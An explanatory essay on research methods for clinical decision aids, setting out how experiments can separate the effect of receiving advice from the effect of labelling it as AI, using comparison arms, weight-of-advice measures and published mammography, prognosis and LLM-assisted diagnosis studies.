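# Comparing AI Decision Aids with Identical Human Advice and Conventional Clinical Tools

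## Decision aids, over-reliance and the missing comparison

Clinicians often make decisions after seeing a recommendation, such as a warning on a prescribing screen, a risk percentage, a computer's reading of a scan or a colleague's opinion. Sometimes they follow a recommendation that is wrong. If it came from an AI system, whether the mistake can fairly be attributed to the AI depends on what the same clinicians would have done with the same recommendation from another source, or with no recommendation.

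Suppose a doctor opens a breathless patient's chest X-ray and sees the text "AI finding: pneumonia, right lower lobe" beside the image. She looks at the right lower lobe, finds some shadowing, writes down pneumonia and orders antibiotics. But the shadowing is fluid caused by heart failure.

What does this show about AI? On its own very little, because at least four explanations fit.

- Any suggestion might have pulled her reading towards it, even one from a medical student. Psychologists call this anchoring: a judgement drifts towards whatever value or idea the person met first.
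- She may defer to expertise. If she thinks the source knows more about X-rays than she does, she might have deferred to a senior radiologist in the same way.
- The film may simply be hard. Fluid and infection can look alike, and she might have written pneumonia with no advice at all.
- She may believe something about AI in particular, for instance that software trained on a huge number of films rarely misses, or that it cannot get tired at four in the morning.

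These explanations can all be partly true at once, but they predict different results when the scene changes. If the film was just hard, the doctor would make the same mistake without the line of text. If the line stays but carries a radiologist's name, anchoring predicts the same mistake. So does deference, perhaps more strongly if she rates radiologists above software. Only a favourable belief about AI predicts that the mistake becomes rarer once the AI label is removed. A doctor who distrusts AI would make it more often without the label.

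When clinicians follow a wrong AI, how much of that comes from receiving advice at all, and how much from the advice being an AI's? A hospital deciding whether to switch a tool off may not need to know, since it may care only that its doctors do worse with the tool than without it. Someone designing a remedy probably does. If doctors overestimate the AI's accuracy, teaching them its error rate might help. If any suggestion sways their reading, whatever its source, that lesson would do little, and it would make more sense to withhold the advice until they have committed to a reading of their own.

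### Kinds of decision aid

A decision aid is any source that gives a clinician a recommendation on a case. The oldest computerised aids follow rules written by people. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated prescribing system built for medical students. When a student entered a drug that broke a rule, an alert showed a general warning and then the details. The student could drop the drug, or override the alert and give a reason. Risk scores are simpler still. Without needing a computer, the clinician adds up points for factors such as age, blood pressure and past illness, and reads off a probability.

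Image classifiers learn from many labelled pictures and assign a finding to each new one. Computer-aided detection, an older related technology, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and leaves the diagnosis to the reader. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes one such tool whose designers intended its marks only as alerts. A reader who had already decided to recall a woman for tests was not supposed to reverse that decision because the tool had marked nothing.

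Language models answer in free text, so they can give a diagnosis together with an argument for it. The 2026 narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but notes that none of the studies it covers tested this directly. If so, AI advice might mislead clinicians more than an alert does. But the cause would be the wording, and an equally fluent note from a colleague might mislead them just as much.

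Conventional tools are decision aids in ordinary use that nobody presents as AI, such as prescribing alerts, risk scores, reference sites and the interpretation that an electrocardiogram machine prints above the trace. The distinction between these tools and AI aids depends on how they are presented and has little to do with how they are built. It therefore matters what researchers tell participants in an experiment about where the advice came from (the source label), which may not match its true origin.

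### Automation bias, a term older than modern AI

The X-ray doctor's mistake is usually called automation bias. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. Another review of clinical studies, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), describes users who become over-reliant on decision support. A fuller definition, which many later papers repeat, came from aviation psychology. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described people who use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, they use the machine's recommendation as a mental shortcut instead of checking the evidence.

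Two kinds of error can follow. An error of omission is a failure to notice or act because the aid flagged nothing. An error of commission is acting on the aid's wrong advice, as the X-ray doctor did. If the software had marked her film as normal and she had then missed a tumour she would otherwise have found, that would have been an error of omission. Despite its name, an error of commission can be a failure to do something, as in the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues, where it meant leaving out a safe medicine after a false alert. For language models, the 2023 article *Black Box Warning* anticipates commission errors such as starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

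The term "automation bias" is about thirty years old. Alberdi and colleagues trace it to Mosier's work with pilots in simulated flight. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) credits a 1999 paper instead, but a 1996 abstract already uses the phrase. *Automation bias*, a cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, called it a "recently documented" factor. The automation was the flight management computer, which plans fuel-efficient routes and diagnoses faults, or, in the laboratory, a program that signalled when a gauge had gone into the red. Researchers later applied the term to clinical decision support, much of which ran on hand-written rules.

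Definitions for AI reuse the older wording almost unchanged. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) lists the same two errors as the earlier papers, with "AI" in place of "automation". The extension is reasonable, but it makes it easy to mistake a familiar effect for a new finding about AI. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) is more careful. It says that automation complacency, a related failure to catch the errors of a usually reliable system, can happen with any type of decision support, and then considers what machine learning might add.

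Definitions of automation bias also differ. The definition from aviation treats it as a way of thinking, so a researcher would need some evidence that the person stopped checking. Gadala (2017), in *Automation bias*, uses the term more broadly, for decision errors that people make with a tool and would not make without it. That definition implies a comparison with having no tool, but neither definition requires a comparison with a person giving the same advice.

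Alberdi and colleagues object to the term "over-reliance" because, they argue, it presupposes a cause, and the wrong cause leads to the wrong remedy. For example, if a mammography tool marks many harmless spots, a reader might spend her time explaining each one away, hurry through the rest of the image and miss a cancer there. The tool would have contributed to her error even though she never deferred to it. This objection seems right, and it also applies to the X-ray doctor. We can observe that her answer matched the AI's, but saying that she relied on it too much is a theory about why.

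### Too much reliance, too little, and compared with whom

Over-reliance can mean following advice when it is wrong or following it more than its accuracy warrants, and authors do not always separate the two meanings. For example, suppose a doctor is right seven times in ten, her decision aid is right nine times in ten, and she cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. If she always follows the aid, she over-relies on it in the first sense in about one case in ten. She does not over-rely on it in the second sense, because always following it is the best she can do.

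Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting correct advice or giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants. A doctor can do both with the same tool in one shift. Goddard describes errors of dismissal, in which users ignore helpful computer advice, and notes that clinicians routinely disable or ignore alarms.

Both terms describe a person's behaviour relative to the quality of the advice. Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation describe it relative to how the same person treats human advice. Aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and appreciation means giving it more. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected two dozen published definitions of aversion, which differ on whether the algorithm has to be better than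 the human and whether the person must have seen it make a mistake. One of them, from Commerford and colleagues in 2019, requires that the computer's advice and the human's be "identical otherwise". Filiz and colleagues' own definition instead requires that people know the algorithm is superior and reject it anyway.

The Commerford definition is the useful one for the X-ray doctor because it specifies the comparison. Aversion or appreciation, in that sense, can't be established by watching only how people treat an algorithm. The definition of automation bias doesn't require a comparison. A study can meet it with a single group of doctors and a faulty program, but the word "automation" then suggests a cause that the study never isolated.

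### How an experiment separates the explanations

No experiment can rerun that doctor's night without the line of text. Researchers can instead compare many doctors or many readings, but the groups must be alike apart from the thing under study. They won't be alike if doctors choose whether to look at the AI reading. Doctors who look are probably unsure, and their films are probably hard, so they would make more mistakes whatever the software displayed.

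With random assignment, chance decides which doctors see "AI" beside the film and which see "radiologist". Tired doctors, careful doctors and beginners then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, as do doctors who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. If enough doctors take part and the groups' results differ by more than chance would usually produce, the label is the likely reason. A group that differs from the AI group in one stated way, as the "radiologist" group does here, is called a comparison arm. The result describes averages, so it doesn't show which explanation was true of a particular doctor on a particular night.

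In a between-participants comparison, each person sees only one version. Filiz and colleagues gave each participant one of six scenarios, including reading MRI scans and choosing recipes, and kept the odds of success identical across all six so that only the setting varied. Participants could not tell that other settings existed. But because people differ a great deal from one another, this design needs many participants to detect a modest effect.

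The comparison can also run within participants, with each person seeing every version. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students each work through nine prescribing scenarios, some with correct alerts, some with incorrect ones and some with none. Each student is compared with themselves, so differences in carelessness between students don't affect the comparison. The drawback is that one version can affect how people respond to the next. A student who has just been fooled by a false alert may distrust the next alert, and a doctor who sees advice first from "AI" and then from "Dr Patel" can guess what the experiment is testing. A doctor who reads the same film twice is also influenced by the first reading. Lyell and colleagues dealt with part of this by randomising the order of the scenarios and the kind of alert paired with each.

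In a common variant, participants answer each case twice, before and after seeing the advice. Goddard used it with general practitioners, who wrote a prescription, saw the computer's suggestion and could then revise. The first answer shows directly whether the doctor would have been wrong without the advice. But asking for that answer also changes the task, because a doctor who has written one down has an opinion to defend, whereas the X-ray doctor saw the AI's finding before forming an opinion.

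In *Automation*, an early report to NASA, Skitka asked how far her group, which had named automation bias, could attribute participants' errors to the automation. Students did a simulated flight task with or without a monitoring program, and she compared the two groups on six events that the program failed to announce. This provided a comparison arm for omission errors but not for commission errors, which she considered logically possible only when an aid exists to give the wrong instruction. Lyell and colleagues later solved this problem by counting how often students left out a safe medicine, which can happen with or without a false alert, so the two rates are comparable.

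Skitka also noticed another possible explanation. Her program always recommended action, while the gauges that contradicted it usually indicated that none was needed. Participants who followed the program might have preferred acting to waiting, whatever the source of the recommendation. She therefore wrote scenarios that reversed the roles for half the participants, so that the gauges indicated a need for action and the computer reported no problem. The same worry applies to an X-ray tool that only adds findings, because a doctor who would rather treat than wait will appear to trust it.

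These experiments compared a decision aid with no aid or with a set of gauges. In another experiment, Skitka seated a second student beside the first as a fellow monitor, but the wrong instruction still came from the program. If the second student had given it instead, the first might have obeyed just as often.

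## What each comparison arm measures

In the AI arm, doctors see the wrong finding under an AI's name. To learn why the X-ray doctor wrote pneumonia, a researcher must compare this arm with another, and there are five main choices.

| Comparison arm | Held constant | What differs from the AI arm | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Cases and type of doctor | The recommendation, its source and the task itself | How do decisions change when doctors receive the AI's advice? |
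| Advice with no source named | Cases and advice | Whether participants hear of any source | Does saying "AI" change anything, compared with saying nothing? |
| Same advice under a human expert's name | Cases, advice and claimed accuracy | A person's name instead of an AI's | Do doctors follow the advice more, or less, because it is an AI's? |
| Same advice under a conventional tool's name | Cases, advice and claimed accuracy | The kind of tool named | Does "AI" matter beyond the fact that a tool produced the advice? |
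| Genuine advice from a real colleague or tool | Cases | Source, content, errors, wording and often timing | Which source leads to better decisions in practice? |

### Checking an answer and producing one

To find out whether the film was simply hard, the obvious choice is the no-advice arm.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, argued for comparing two groups that both receive advice. They gave chest X-rays, written findings and a proposed diagnosis to radiologists and to physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Their first reason was that doctors can already ask colleagues or consult other software, so "no advice" is not always the realistic alternative to an AI. Their second was that advice changes the task. Without it, a doctor has to search the whole film, think of conditions that could explain what she sees and choose among them, whereas a doctor who has just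 read "pneumonia, right lower lobe" can look at one lobe and check whether the finding fits.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, repeated the argument and cited research on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Giving a doctor AI advice rather than no advice therefore changes the kind of work she does as well as her source of information. If both groups receive advice, they do the same work, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to the source.

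The answer form in the 2021 experiment asked participants whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis, and they typed their own only if they disagreed. When the advice was wrong, Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement as a correct diagnosis. A doctor with no advice has nothing to agree with, so an unaided group would have needed a different form and probably stricter marking. Suppose a patient has heart failure and the proposed diagnosis is pneumonia. A doctor who rejects the advice and writes "collapsed lung" scores as correct, but an unaided doctor who writes the same thing would normally score as wrong.

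A no-advice comparison seems unable to isolate trust in AI, but the no-advice arm is still needed. If an AI finding leads doctors to check a diagnosis instead of searching for one, that change is part of the tool's effect, and a hospital would want to count it. To separate this effect from trust, a researcher could add a group whose form includes the question "Is this pneumonia?", so that doctors check a diagnosis nobody has recommended.

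The timing of the advice also matters. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague. Goddard collected a first answer before showing the advice, which is more like that consultation than like software that displays its finding as soon as the doctor opens the case.

### The same advice under two names

Researchers measure the effect of the name alone by keeping the recommendation identical and changing who gets credit for it. In the 2021 experiment, one group read that the findings came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the other that they came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions claimed a performance record on par with experts in the field, and human experts had prepared all the advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) used a similar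 design with people recruited online. The researchers generated the advice by averaging the answers of about 50 earlier participants. They told both groups that the source was 80% accurate and marked the advice with a small icon of a person or a computer.

The claims about the AI's accuracy and the radiologist's have to match because people respond strongly to such claims. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality. If only the AI's description includes an impressive accuracy figure, the experiment measures the effect of that figure along with the effect of the label "AI" or "radiologist".

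Let W(s) be the share of wrong decisions when wrong advice carries the label s, and let W(no advice) be the share of wrong decisions on the same cases without advice. Then:

Advice effect = W(human) − W(no advice)

Label effect = W(AI) − W(human)

Total effect = W(AI) − W(no advice) = advice effect + label effect

The last line always holds because W(human) is added once and subtracted once. The human-label arm therefore doesn't change the total, only how it is divided. The example below uses invented numbers for two hospitals.

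| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with no advice | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong with bad advice under a human label | 50% | 30% |
| Wrong with bad advice under an AI label | 54% | 54% |
| Advice effect | 30 points | 10 points |
| Label effect | 4 points | 24 points |
| Total effect | 34 points | 34 points |

At Hospital A, 30 of the 34 points come from receiving advice at all, so its doctors would do nearly as badly with a radiologist's wrong suggestion. At Hospital B, 24 of the 34 points come from labeling the advice as AI, because its doctors resist a radiologist's wrong suggestion fairly well but accept the same suggestion from an AI.

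A study with only a no-advice arm and an AI arm would report 20% and 54% at both hospitals. Recruiting more doctors would make the estimate of the 34-point difference more precise, but it would not show how to divide that difference among its causes.

The two effects can also have opposite signs. If 60% of doctors went wrong under the human label, the advice effect would be 40 points and the label effect would be minus 6 points. These doctors would be warier of the AI than of a radiologist but would still do far worse with the AI than with no advice, so it would make no sense to ask what share of the harm is due to the label.

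The same subtraction works for benefits. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked people to identify the period of a painting. Before seeing advice, people were right 65.7% of the time. Accuracy then rose by 7.1 points in the group with the human icon and by 11.8 points in the group with the computer icon, so the label accounts for 4.7 of the 11.8 points. On a sarcasm-recognition task, both groups gained 3.3 points. A label effect measured on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

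### The split depends on the reference label

The human label used as a baseline can itself influence doctors. If they respect radiologists, part of the advice effect in the formula is due to Dr Johnson's title. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Hospital A's doctors also see the same bad advice once with no source named and once under the name of a familiar risk score.

| Reference label | Wrong decisions | Advice effect | Label effect of "AI" |
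|---|---|---|---|
| No source named | 45% | 25 points | 9 points |
| Radiologist | 50% | 30 points | 4 points |
| Conventional tool | 52% | 32 points | 2 points |

The label effect ranges from 2 to 9 points, even though the AI arm is the same in every row and the total is always 34 points. Each row compares "AI" with a different alternative, so no single value is the true label effect, and a report of one is incomplete unless it names the alternative.

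*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) presented medical advice under the labels "human", "AI" and "human + AI". Readers rated the advice as more reliable when it was labeled "human" than when it was labeled "AI", though the difference was small (about 0.28 standard deviations). Ratings for "AI" and "human + AI" did not differ, so a study that compared only those two labels would have found no label effect. The study measured ratings of advice, not decisions, but decisions could depend on the choice of comparison in the same way.

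The supposed human adviser can also differ between comparisons. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), members of the public judged advice about whether X-rays showed a fracture. The human advice supposedly came from other participants in the first experiment and from expert radiologists in the second. The researchers switched to radiologists because they expected this to increase aversion to the algorithm. Both are human-label comparisons, but only the radiologists resemble the people a doctor would normally consult.

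When a study doesn't name the source of its advice, participants can still guess it. *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making* (2024) deliberately left the source unnamed in a task where people guessed the number of coins in a jar, saw some advice and guessed again. In the 2025 experiment *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists read psychological advice without being told who wrote it. They could not distinguish the AI's advice from the experts', yet about 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. The belief may have caused the preference, or they may have credited an expert with whatever they already liked. Either way, an unlabelled group probably includes both people who imagine a human and people who imagine an AI. Asking them afterwards which they imagined would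 help, though the answer could reflect how good they thought the advice was.

The measured effect of a label, compared with no label, can also depend on the text. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compared the same advice with different labels and with none. Readers rated AI-style advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. The expert label made comparatively little difference to expert-style advice, perhaps because that advice already sounded like an expert's.

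A conventional tool's label solves a different problem. In the human-label comparison, "AI" differs from "radiologist" both in being a machine and in being AI. Adding a tool label separates these:

W(AI) − W(human) = [W(AI) − W(tool)] + [W(tool) − W(human)]

The first bracket measures the effect of adding the word "AI" to the name of an ordinary tool. The second measures the difference between a tool and a person. With Hospital A's invented numbers, each bracket is 2 points, so only half of its small label effect is specific to AI.

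*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) compared advice attributed to a conventional tool with identical advice attributed to a human. In the trial, 283 palliative care professionals estimated whether patients with advanced cancer would survive the next two weeks. One group was told that the advice came from PiPS-B14, an established prognostic tool, and the other that it came from another clinician. The participants moved further towards the advice when it was attributed to the tool, which was not described as AI. If the trial had used an AI label and found the same difference, readers might easily have taken it for enthusiasm about AI.

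However, the labels in this trial were not perfectly matched. The PiPS-B14 group read that the tool had been as accurate as a doctor's or nurse's prediction. In the other group, doctors thought they were hearing from a nurse, while nurses and other staff thought they were hearing from a doctor. Some of the difference between the groups could reflect the stated accuracy or what one profession thinks of another.

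### Advice from real colleagues and real tools

A real colleague's advice differs from an AI's in more than its label. The colleague makes different mistakes, sounds more or less sure, and can answer questions. Gaube and colleagues point out that automated recommendations typically don't allow back-and-forth conversation. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that their own test with dermatologists used an unknown human source, whereas in practice doctors usually get advice from someone they know and trust. A human-label arm therefore measures how doctors respond to a stranger with good credentials.

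The genuine-advice arm suits a hospital choosing between an AI and a second reader, because it compares the two as the hospital would use them, although the result is hard to explain. If doctors do better with the second reader, they may be better at judging when to trust her, or she may have been right more often. Comparing only the cases where both sources were wrong would remove some of the difference in accuracy. But those cases are probably unusually hard, and the second reader and the AI may have been wrong in different ways.

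Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, describe the choice between identical text and natural advice as a trade-off. Identical text isolates the effect of the label but removes the tone and reasoning by which people normally recognise a source. Natural advice keeps those cues, but its content and quality may also vary. As a compromise, they varied style and label separately. They rewrote AI-generated financial advice in the styles of a financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Of the 285 American adults in the study, some saw the correct label, some saw a wrong one and some saw none.

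Style had broader effects than the label. The expert label mainly made readers think that the source knew more, while style influenced how they judged the message and its safety. The participants were members of the public who reported what they would feel comfortable doing with someone else's money problem, so we can infer little about doctors from the size of these effects. The design is still worth copying, because a label experiment in which Dr Johnson writes exactly like a machine may underestimate how much a real Dr Johnson would sway her colleagues. Researchers could test this by swapping the AI's and the radiologist's phrasing.

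### Why an experiment needs right and wrong advice

W is calculated only from decisions made after wrong advice. Suppose it is 50% under the human label and 54% under the AI label, as at Hospital A. Doctors may trust the AI more, and so follow both its correct and its wrong advice slightly more often. Or they may check its advice less well, and so follow wrong advice more often but correct advice no more often than under the human label.

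To distinguish these, let F be the share of doctors who follow the advice. The quantity of interest is the interaction of source and accuracy, which is the label's effect on following wrong advice minus its effect on following right advice:

Interaction = [F(AI, wrong) − F(human, wrong)] − [F(AI, right) − F(human, right)]

The interaction is the increase in following wrong advice under the AI label, compared with the human label, minus the increase in following right advice. If doctors follow wrong advice 4 percentage points more often under the AI label, and right advice 84% of the time instead of 80%, the interaction is 4 − 4 = 0, which fits a general increase in trust. If they instead follow right advice 80% of the time under both labels, the interaction is 4 − 0 = 4 points, which fits worse checking.

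Whether an AI label increases trust in general or worsens checking matters for patients. Suppose 100 doctors each read eight cases, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. If the label increases trust in general, the doctors make 24 more correct decisions on the first six cases and 8 more errors on the other two, a net gain of 16 correct decisions. If it worsens checking, they make 8 more errors with no gain. An experiment that showed only wrong advice would get the same result either way, so researchers might reject a label that helped overall.

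Gaube and colleagues used this mix of six and two in 2021, reasoning that a hospital would only deploy a system that was usually right. They found no clear interaction in either group of physicians. However, their test used odds, which can give a different result from percentage points. For example, a rise of four percentage points multiplies the odds of following advice by about 1.17 when it starts from 50%, but by about 1.31 when it starts from 80%. There may also be little room for an increase if doctors already follow nearly all the right advice.

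An experiment that gives only correct advice can't measure how people respond to wrong advice. The 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues gave physicians only correct diagnoses, so agreeing with the advice was the same as being accurate. Overall accuracy was higher when the advice was labeled as coming from AI, but the same willingness to agree might have caused more errors if some of the advice had been wrong. The researchers left out wrong advice to test an ideal case, and because they worried that, with only eight cases, a few errors might lead participants to dismiss the adviser as incompetent.

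Including errors in the advice may lower physicians' ratings of AI advice more than their ratings of human advice. Physicians rated correct AI advice lower in the 2021 experiment, which included errors, than in the 2023 one, while their ratings of human advice hardly differed. The two samples were recruited about two years apart, so the errors may not explain the difference. Researchers should still keep the proportion of errors equal under both labels and close to that of the tool in question.

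Splitting results by whether the advice was right is fairly common. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, counted thirteen studies that did so, and these often found that wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic performance. The split shows whether people can tell good advice from bad, but a study also needs a second source of advice to show whether they do this less well because the advice comes from an AI.

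People can follow two sources equally often and still treat them differently. In the first experiment by van Maanen and colleagues, 46 people agreed with 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the wrong advice, and the label made no clear difference to either rate. But they took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. It best explained the delay as people gathering evidence equally fast under both labels but requiring more of it for the AI. The participants were members of the public doing a quick task under time pressure, so the result may not apply to a radiologist who has ten minutes to read a difficult film.

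### Measuring how far a number moves

Many clinical judgements are numbers, such as a dose or a probability, and a doctor can accept part of the advice. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 10 mg of a drug, an aid recommends 20 mg, and she settles on 14 mg. Her weight of advice is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4, meaning she moved 40% of the way towards the recommendation. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The formula also works for reductions, so if she plans 20 mg, is advised to give 10 mg and chooses 16 mg, the result is again 0.4.

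With two labels, the label effect is the difference between the average weights given to the advice under each label. In the trial by Bruun and colleagues, the average weight was 0.44 when the advice was labelled as the prognostic tool's and 0.31 when it was labelled as another clinician's. At those weights, someone who first put a patient's chance of survival at 60% and then received advice of 90% would revise that estimate to about 73% with the tool's label and 69% with the clinician's. Bruun and colleagues say the clinical importance of such a difference is unclear.

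The first estimate serves here as an imperfect substitute for a no-advice arm. The formula attributes the whole change to the advice, but some people revise an estimate simply because they look at the case again. A group that answers twice without advice would show how much of the change comes from looking again.

The formula also fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave 157 British general practitioners the output of a cancer risk calculator and had to exclude 7% of responses for this reason. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also warns that the weight can be extreme when the two numbers are close. For example, a doctor who plans 19 mg, is advised 20 mg and chooses 21 mg has a weight of 2. Researchers usually limit extreme values,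 but they do so in different ways. Pálfi and colleagues set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed values from −5 to 5. Averages from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

A mean weight can also be unlike most of the individual responses behind it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) gives 0.3 as the typical mean in this kind of experiment and warns that it may conceal a mixture of strategies. For example, the general practitioners' mean weight was 0.54, but only 12% of their responses fell near the midpoint between their own estimate and the calculator's. They ignored the calculator in 29% of responses and adopted its figure completely in 27%.

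How doctors' responses to advice vary can matter more for safety than the average response. If ten doctors each move 40% of the way towards a dangerous dose, all ten patients may still receive a tolerable amount. If four doctors adopt the dose and six ignore it, the average is the same but four patients are in danger. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured separately whether people moved towards the advice and how far they moved. In their tasks for the public, the label affected whether people moved but had no detectable effect on how far.

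Weight of advice doesn't by itself reveal over-reliance, because good advice deserves a high weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows that if a person takes a weighted average of her first estimate and the advice, a weight of w on the advice means she treats it as w / (1 − w) times as precise as her own estimate. The doctor with a weight of 0.4 treats the aid as two-thirds as precise as herself, and a weight of 0.5 would mean she considers them equally precise. Pálfi and colleagues note that a weight of 0.5 gives the most accurate result when the adviser is a random member of the same population as the person advised.

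Participants in the palliative care trial had read that the prognostic tool was about as accurate as clinicians like themselves, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable if the tool's errors were largely independent of their own. They preferred the tool to the supposed colleague, giving it a weight of 0.44 compared with 0.31, but under that assumption they still relied on it slightly too little.

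## What studies with only an AI source can and cannot show

Several experiments often cited as proof of over-reliance on AI attributed every recommendation to an AI system. Some compared wrong advice with right advice, and others compared advice with no advice. None attributed the same wrong advice to a person, so they cannot separate the effect of the advice itself from the effect of labeling it as AI advice.

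### Right and wrong suggestions from the same AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied how AI suggestions affect radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a newly developed AI product, though no such product existed. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

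| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Followed the wrong suggestion, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

The first two columns both show accuracy for readings made with an AI suggestion on the screen, not accuracy before and after the AI was introduced. The last column is calculated by subtraction and is an upper limit, because a reader can reject the suggested category and still choose another wrong one.

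When a suggestion was right, readers who chose the correct category were agreeing with it, so the first column also shows how often readers followed right suggestions. Inexperienced readers followed about 80% of the right suggestions and up to 80% of the wrong ones. Someone who accepted 80% of suggestions, whether or not they were right, would produce much the same figures. The very experienced readers distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones, but they still miscategorized more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

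This is good evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead radiologists at every level of experience. Each reader saw a given mammogram with only one suggestion, so the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points. The study does not show how large the effect would be in real screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

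The experiment doesn't show that readers followed the suggestions because they came from an AI. A junior radiologist who has just watched a senior colleague grade ten mammograms correctly might accept the colleague's next mistake as readily as an AI's. The differences between experience levels don't show it either, since juniors probably defer more to everyone.

A second group could show how much the AI label matters by reading the same mammograms with the same 50 categories attributed to an experienced radiologist. This group would also need to see the ten correct suggestions at the start, so that the radiologist had the same track record as the AI. If inexperienced readers in this group got 50% of the 12 mammograms right, instead of about 20%, the AI label would account for about 30 percentage points of the error rate in the AI group. If they also got about 20% right, the label would have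 made little difference.

In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each AI output, teaching them how the system produces it and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Only the last suggestion would clearly also apply to bad advice from a colleague.

A percentage of accepted errors can also mislead without a comparison. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each, and every case included a recommendation labelled as AI. Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half. But they could only accept or reject, so someone choosing at random would also accept about half.

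Participants accepted about two-thirds of the AI's recommendations, although fewer than half were correct and the screen told them after every case whether the AI had been right. Their choices weren't random, because they accepted about 84% of the correct recommendations. The high acceptance rate may reflect trust in AI, or a general tendency to approve a plausible diagnosis that is already written down. To find out which, the researchers could show a second group the same diagnoses labelled as a physician's, and a third group the same diagnoses with no source. If the AI label has a specific effect, the group that sees it would accept more wrong diagnoses than the other groups, without a matching increase in correct ones.

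### Errors planted in a language model's advice

When researchers randomly assign which physicians see AI errors on the same cases, case difficulty cannot explain a difference between the groups. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians the same six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations with errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

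Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers, giving credit for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

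Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the 14-point average. If performance on the other three was unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Physicians could also choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who never looked may have further reduced the average loss.

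The trial shows that errors in the advice made these physicians' diagnoses worse. Its design can't establish the published conclusion that the errors did so "by inducing automation bias", because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies only these two parallel groups. A physician who treats ChatGPT exactly like a textbook would also do worse if either source contained errors.

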